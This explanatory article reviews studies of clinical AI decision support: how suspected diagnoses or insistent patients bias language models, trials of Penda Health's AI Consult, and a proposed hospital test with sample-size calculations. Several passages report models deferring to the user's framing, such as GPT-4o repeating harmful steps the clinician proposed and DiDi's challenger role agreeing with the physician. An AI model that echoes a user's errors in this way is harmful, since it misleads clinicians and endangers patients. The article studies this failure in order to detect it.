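| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 | 85.2% | 72.8% | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 | 81.0% | 75.5% | 5.5 |

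When o1-mini made the diagnosis, accuracy with the insistent patient rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues conclude that separating conversation from diagnosis makes the system more robust.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because o1-mini was also better at questioning the patient. When it held the consultation and made the diagnosis itself, it was right 87.2% of the time with the neutral patient and 85.1% with the insistent one, a loss of 2.1 points. It did better this way than any of the combinations in the table. When another model held the consultation, o1-mini's accuracy with the insistent patient was 10 to 21 points lower. Zuo and colleagues suggest that weaker models reinforce the patient's story during the consultation, and that the story then reaches o1-mini in the transcript.

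Their measure of recovery also mixes general accuracy with resistance to bias. They report that the combined system recovered 139% of what Gemini 1.5 Pro had lost to the insistent patient. But the loss itself only shrank from 7.0 points to 5.5 with Gemini, and it grew with GPT-4o. The rest of Gemini's improvement came from o1-mini's higher accuracy with any patient.

In both arrangements, a model made the final choice from the full record after the consultation had ended, so the experiment varied which model decided but not whether the decision was separate from the consultation. A test of separation would use the same model throughout. For example, o1-mini could hold the consultation and then either answer in the same conversation or pass a list of findings, without the patient's opinion, to a new instance of o1-mini. A cheaper model for the conversation may still save money or make the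 conversation more fluent, but Zuo and colleagues did not measure fluency.

They did test three instructions by adding each one to the same model. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with the insistent patient for all six, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to watch for bias in what the patient said changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points. The results for doctors are similar, in that a warning about bias helps less reliably than a broader review of the case.

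An instruction to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions fits that pattern less well. It lowered accuracy for four of the six models, by as much as 7 points, although it should have refocused them on the findings. One possible reason is that the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out the separation. Another is that a patient's account of pain or weakness is subjective but often essential.

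The insistent patient was an extreme case who never wavered and used medical terms few patients know. All six models are now old, and the two most accurate lost much less accuracy than the other four, so the experiment gives a poor estimate of how much a real patient would mislead a current model. Its most useful finding for a hospital is that a misleading frame can remain in a transcript and affect a second model that reads it.

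### Questions for the doctor

*Dialogical AI for Cognitive Bias Mitigation in Medical Diagnosis* (Guiducci, Saulle and colleagues, 2026) describes Diagnostic Dialogue (DiDi), a prototype that uses GPT-4o to challenge the clinician instead of the model's own answer. DiDi searches the patient's documents and a collection of guidelines before it responds. It has three roles. The Framework Coach guides the doctor from facts to hypotheses to evaluation, the Socratic Guide only asks questions, and the Red Team Partner argues for an alternative with evidence from the documents. The doctor can ask for a role, and the software also chooses one based on what the doctor types, such as the Red Team Partner in response to a confident conclusion.

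The team tried DiDi at a surgical hospital in Arezzo, Italy, on complex cases chosen to test it. In one, a physician was completely certain that a patient's bleeding after surgery came from an injury at home. ChatGPT described the diagnosis as "very solid". DiDi prompted the physician to consider how a simple injury could explain such severe bleeding and the signs of arterial bleeding on the scan, and flagged that the patient took a blood-thinning form of aspirin.

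In another case, a physician suspected Guillain-Barré syndrome, which damages nerves outside the brain and spinal cord and usually weakens both legs. DiDi generated a question about whether that fitted a patient with one paralysed leg and an abnormal foot reflex, a sign of damage to the brain or spinal cord, and the physician changed the diagnosis. This is close to deliberate reflection, with the software supplying the findings that count against the doctor's first idea. A similar question about why one of Mrs Hall's legs was more swollen than the other could have drawn her doctor's attention to her calf, if somebody had recorded the difference.

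Later in the same case, the physician mentioned that the patient had worked as a mechanic and asked whether there could be a connection. DiDi, in its Red Team role, replied that the literature confirmed a strong correlation with solvent exposure and that this supported a toxic cause. The link may be real, but the physician had suggested it, and DiDi offered only evidence that supported her idea, even though the Red Team role is designed to oppose her. Guiducci and colleagues present the exchange as a success, but it could equally be an example of the agreement they want to prevent.

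The pilot did not measure accuracy, and the team plans a randomised trial. The comparison with ChatGPT does not isolate the effect of challenging the doctor, because the two systems also differed in other ways. DiDi kept the last ten turns of the conversation, while ChatGPT received every prompt in a new session. DiDi also had its own search system and more predictable settings. A trial could give every doctor the same model, documents and conversation history, and have the software challenge only half of them. It should include cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis is right, because the same questions could lead the doctor to abandon it.

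## Testing and monitoring in hospitals and clinics

DiDi's developers have not yet run their trial, but clinics in Nairobi already use software that flags possible problems with clinicians' decisions during real consultations. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around the city, calls its tool AI Consult. Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice, and who diagnoses and prescribes independently. AI Consult's comments on the officer's notes can correct her, but they are based only on what she has entered about the patient.

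### A reviewer that reads the clinician's notes

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024, and it responded only when an officer pressed a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which runs in the background. Whenever the officer finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (chief complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication), the software sends what she has entered so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks a comment she can open. Red opens a message she must acknowledge before continuing, although she can still leave her decision unchanged.

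This timing gives the model some independence from the officer's opinion. If she completes her notes before she enters a diagnosis, the model's first comments are based only on the findings, unless she has already written her suspicion in the notes. When the model later checks the diagnosis, its input also includes her opinion.

Penda gave the tool to about half of its officers, chosen at random within each clinic, and compared almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, diagnostic errors were 16% less common among officers with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%), and treatment errors were 13% less common. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% of visits without it had a diagnostic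 error.

The benefit depended on officers acting on the alerts. In the first month, officers often left red alerts unresolved, and diagnostic errors were only 6% less common with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached the officers and showed each one how their performance compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its instructions, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

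The physicians on the panel could judge only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490), and a fuller note may make the same diagnosis look better supported. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a diagnosis was wrong (kappa 0.23). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### A trial that followed the patients

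A later trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

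Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. For example, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the rest. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so the result makes a very large benefit unlikely but leaves a small one possible.

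The notes improved again. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the consultations, and the odds that they rated a recorded diagnosis as appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. Many of Penda's patients have minor infections that clear up regardless of what the officer writes, which may be why better diagnoses did not visibly change the outcome. Another possible explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care.

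Neither study ran the model both with and without the officer's diagnosis. The studies are good evidence that a model that reads clinicians' notes can help them, but they can't show how often the model adopted an officer's mistake.

### When nobody recorded the finding

AI Consult can flag missing information, but Penda had to limit how often it did. In early tests, the software raised red alerts for so many gaps in the history that officers would have had to change how they worked drastically to deal with them all. Penda made the rule more lenient, although a missing vital sign still triggers a red alert. Such a change could easily remove a question about Mrs Hall's calf or her coach journey.

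The tool can also be wrong when it raises no concerns. In the first study, the physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the model's last comment on the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. The colours therefore help indicate how likely an error is. The true error rate may be higher, because the physicians read the same notes as the model and could not see what the officer had left out.

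A model's output may even present an unrecorded finding as normal. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which officers had used the first version of AI Consult. In one type of error, the output described a patient as having no signs of dehydration when the officer had recorded nothing about hydration. A reader would take that as evidence against dehydration, although nobody had checked for it.

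The same review found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses (7.8%). Officers wholly or partly adopted it in 67 of these cases, but follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. In 118 cases, the tool reduced a risk that the physicians had identified in the officer's original notes. These figures do not apply directly to the second version, which gives shorter comments at several points in the visit. In the later trial, physicians judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They reviewed only red alerts, so their review could not catch green ticks that the model gave wrongly.

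When a finding is missing, the tool helps most if it prompts the clinician to go back to the patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credits AI Consult with helping her find it, but she still had to use the stethoscope because the software had no other way to get that information.

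### Second opinions in a Boston emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced internal medicine physicians on 76 emergency cases at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study used patients' actual records, but the model played no part in their care. The model and each physician listed up to five diagnoses at three stages. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the model. The table shows how often a list included the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

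| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model led the first physician by nine cases and the second by 13. At admission, it led the first physician by only two.

The model's diagnoses were not independent of the clinicians' judgments. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists what the model received. At triage, it had the patient's complaint and vital signs, the nurse's note and a "presumptive diagnosis". At the second stage, it also had the emergency physician's account of her reasoning, and at the third, the admitting team's assessment and plan.

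The two physicians read the same material as o1, so the comparison is fair, and it suggests that o1 made better use of a real emergency record than they did. But the rise from 67% to 82% reflects both new test results and access to other doctors' conclusions. A model that copied the admitting team's diagnosis would also have scored well at the last stage if the team was usually right.

The comparison also can't show how o1 would have performed without the presumptive diagnosis, or with a wrong one. The researchers could find out by deleting the clinicians' conclusions from the same 76 records and rerunning the model. The sample would still be small, come from one hospital, and include only patients ill enough to be admitted.

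In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, researcher Adam Rodman told Narang (2026) that the most obvious use of the technology is to detect when doctors may be going in the wrong direction. He also described LLMs as "really good at integrating information that a physician curates". These remarks conflict, because a physician who is going in the wrong direction also curates the information the model receives. A hospital needs to test a model on records that contain such errors before using it to catch them.

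### A test before release

A hospital can run such a test on the software it plans to install, using old cases. Staff would choose patients with a diagnosis confirmed by a scan, an operation or later follow-up, and prepare four versions of each case. In Mrs Hall's case, the findings would be the same in every version and only one line would change.

| Version | Added line |
|---|---|
| No suspected diagnosis | None |
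| Correct diagnosis | "I suspect a pulmonary embolism." |
| Wrong diagnosis | "I suspect acute heart failure." |
| Wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague | "The senior physician suspects acute heart failure." |

Comparing the last two versions shows how much a clinician's rank influences the model's output. The wrong diagnosis should be one that a competent doctor might make. The best source is patient records, because some will contain a wrong working diagnosis that staff later corrected.

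The first version should keep Mrs Hall's history of heart failure, which is a fact, but leave out "query flare-up", which is an opinion. If the software can search the chart, staff also need to remove the suspected diagnosis from earlier notes, or the model will find it there. They should test the complete product with its usual instructions, because the same model may behave differently in another system.

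The test can't measure how the original suspicion affected what staff recorded. If nobody asked about the calf, none of the four versions will mention it.

Graders who do not know which version they are reading should decide whether each answer is right. The hospital has to define "right" in advance, for example as having the true diagnosis among the first three. It can then compare each framed version with the version that contains no suspected diagnosis, using three measures:

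- **Correct answers lost** are cases in which the model is right without a suggestion and wrong with one.
- **Wrong answers repaired** are cases in which it is wrong without a suggestion and right with one.
- **Harmful steps repeated** are dangerous actions that the clinician proposed and the model then recommended, counted separately for each level of severity.

The first two should be considered together because copying increases both. Some answers will change by chance, so the hospital should run the version without a diagnosis twice to see how often the answers differ.

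For the third measure, staff would add a few unsafe next steps to the versions with a wrong diagnosis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford and Microsoft study of 61 published cases, did the same. Staff would not count steps that the model recommends unprompted. A single average could hide the most important result. In the study, GPT-4o repeated 88% of the moderately harmful steps and 78% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 answers. Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 34% and 11%.

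Tests on potentially fatal steps need a large sample, even when the model repeats none of them. If a model repeats none of 27 such steps, its true rate of repeating them could still be as high as about 11%. If it repeats none of 300, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose that a wrong suggested diagnosis changes 8% of cases from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, a net loss of 5 percentage points. The standard paired test, McNemar's test, ignores the cases that stay the same and asks whether the changes in the two directions differ by more than chance would produce. If b and c are the shares that change in each direction, the number of cases needed is approximately:

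n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² ÷ (b − c)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With b = 0.08 and c = 0.03:

n = [1.96 × √0.11 + 0.84 × √0.1075]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 343

With 343 cases, a typical result for a model that is right 70% of the time on its own would look like this:

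| | Right with the wrong suggestion | Wrong with the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a suggestion | 213 | 27 |
| Wrong without a suggestion | 10 | 93 |

Twenty-seven of the model's answers change from right to wrong, and 10 change from wrong to right. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The hospital should report both numbers, because a model with 27 changes in each direction would show no net change in accuracy even though its answers depended heavily on what the doctor had typed.

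Using the same cases with and without the suggestion greatly reduces the number needed. If the hospital used a different set of patients for each version, it would need nearly 1,400 in each set to detect a fall from 70% to 65%. But 343 cases are enough only for an effect of the assumed size. If the wrong suggestion changed 6% of cases for the worse and 3% for the better, the hospital would need about 780. It would also need a separate calculation to compare the junior doctor's suggestion with the senior colleague's, or to draw conclusions about one group of patients.

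All of these are distinct cases. Running one case 20 times gives a good estimate of how the model handles that patient, but adds little information about the next one. Lopez and colleagues therefore grouped their answers by case in the statistical analysis. How much the repetition adds depends on how similar the effect is within a case. If ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between cases, and each case has m runs, then:

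equivalent number of independent cases = total runs ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If 61 cases are each run 20 times and answers to the same case have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the 1,220 answers provide about as much information as 116 independent ones. More runs per case would never raise that above 122. Repeated runs are still useful for finding a dangerous recommendation that appears only occasionally, because a single run would probably miss it.

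A hospital that runs 61 cases once would detect the net loss of 5 points only about one time in five, so a result that is not statistically significant does not show that the software is safe. The hospital should decide before testing how large a loss it will accept, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse.

Penda designed AI Consult to make it easy to replace GPT-4o with another model. A hospital would need to repeat the test after changing the model or the instructions.

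### Silent use and a stored first answer

Testing on old cases can't show everything that happens in a working clinic. In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients, but nobody treating them sees its output. Penda did this for the officers without AI Consult, so it could count the alerts they would have received.

Hiding correct alerts from clinicians during a silent trial can harm patients. One patient in the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died after the model had generated several red alerts that the officer could not see. The reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if someone had seen and followed them. A hospital that runs a silent trial should decide in advance who, if anyone, will look at the most serious alerts. Acting on them would make the trial less informative about unaided care, but ignoring a credible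 warning may be hard to defend.

Once the software is in use, the hospital can keep part of this arrangement. For each patient, the system would generate one answer from the findings alone, before the clinician enters her diagnosis, and store it with a timestamp. After she enters her diagnosis, it would generate the answer she sees. Any difference between the two would show how her opinion changed the answer. In the Kenyan trial, the model cost about four US cents per patient, so a second answer from a similar system would add little expense.

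The stored answer is not fully independent of the clinician, because the notes may already contain her suspicion and her choice of tests certainly reflects it. The equivalent precaution for sepsis scores is to count only those from before the clinician acted.

### When high agreement is a warning

Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians and the software agree, but that count means little without knowing who was right. Suppose a hospital reviews 1,000 patients whose correct diagnoses it later established, and finds that clinicians were right in 850 cases. The table gives invented results for the software before and after an update.

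| | Agreed when the clinician was right | Agreed when she was wrong | Overall agreement | Clinicians' errors challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 780 of 850 | 40 of 150 | 82% | 110 of 150 |
| After the update | 830 of 850 | 120 of 150 | 95% | 30 of 150 |

Overall agreement rose from 82% to 95%. Clinicians would probably find the new version less annoying, because it wrongly disagrees with them 20 times instead of 70. But it now agrees with 120 of their 150 errors, which makes it much worse than the old version if the hospital installed the software to catch errors.

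High agreement between the software and clinicians is reassuring only where clinicians are seldom wrong. If clinicians are wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases and the software agrees with them 95% of the time, it disagrees in only 50 cases. Even if every disagreement concerned a real error, the software could flag no more than a third of the errors.

A model's agreement with clinicians can rise quickly if it copies their diagnoses. When Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the diagnoses physicians had made in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the share of its answers with at least three diagnoses in common with the physician's rose from 8% to 79%. Comparing such answers with ones stored before the clinician gave her view would show that most of the agreement was new.

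Penda's main measure, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert, has a similar weakness. An officer can clear an alert by improving the patient's care, but also by adding a sentence to her notes or accepting bad advice. The physicians' ratings suggest that much of the improvement was real, because visits with unresolved alerts had more errors and officers who had the tool made fewer errors. Without those ratings, Penda would have known only that its officers were agreeing with the model more often.

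Confirmed diagnoses are an imperfect check because they may leave out conditions that both the clinician and the software overlooked. A hospital that reviews only disagreements between the two will also miss these cases, so it should review a random sample of agreements and make follow-up calls to those patients. For a smaller sample, a second clinician could take a fresh history without seeing the first, which might reveal a symptom missing from the record, such as a painful calf.

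### Learning from missed cases

Reviewers can also work backwards from patients who died unexpectedly, moved to intensive care or returned with a different diagnosis. For each patient, they need the exact text the model received at the time, its stored first answer, the answer the clinician saw and how the clinician responded. Mrs Hall might eventually return to the hospital because of her clot, and the remedy would depend on where the process failed.

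| What the reviewers find | What the hospital could change |
|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the calf pain | The questions that staff or software ask |
| The record contained it, but neither answer mentioned a clot | The model or its instructions |
| The first answer mentioned a clot, but the one the doctor saw did not | How much of the doctor's opinion the model receives |
| The doctor saw the suggestion and rejected it | How the software presents evidence, or how staff respond |

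Penda's reviewers also reviewed 12 patient safety reports from the first study. In three, the officer did not have the tool, and its alerts might have helped her avoid the problem. In another three, the officer had the tool but did not see or follow its advice. In three more, the model did not suggest a safer course. For example, it missed a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy. In the last three, the officer had not entered the necessary detail or the patient had left too soon.

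Twelve reports are few for almost 40,000 visits, given that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about three in ten of the visits they rated. Most of those errors presumably caused little or no harm, but staff also can't report mistakes that nobody noticed. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe. Most hospitals also can't wait for death rates to show whether it is. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the Kenyan trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare outcomes such as death and hospital admission.

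### What current rules ask for

According to Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its scope, so the trial needed ethical approval but not permission to test a device. Other countries regulate some AI decision support software, but their rules mostly don't mention the clinician's influence on it.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance finalised in September 2022 and revised in January 2026. Among other conditions, the software must serve health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let professionals review the basis for a recommendation so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. The last condition protects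 against blind trust in the software, but gives less protection when the software repeats the clinician's own framing. For example, an assistant could show Mrs Hall's doctor a clear list of reasons to diagnose heart failure, all of which the doctor had typed herself.

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, classes AI software as high-risk if an outside body has to certify it under medical device law. This covers most software that informs diagnosis. Developers must manage foreseeable risks, test for accuracy and robustness, and monitor the product after sale. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

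Reporting standards apply to published research. The Kenyan trial followed CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for trials of AI. Under this checklist, researchers should report the software version, how they selected its input data and how they handled missing data. Under TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, researchers studying language models should give details of their prompts. Those details can show whether a model received the clinician's diagnosis, but researchers do not have to test the model without the diagnosis.

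None of these documents specifically requires a developer or hospital to run the same case with and without a suspected diagnosis. A regulator could reasonably treat this test as part of the AI Act's robustness requirement, since a wrong working diagnosis is a foreseeable input. Until one does, a hospital that wants the results will have to ask the vendor for them or run the test itself.
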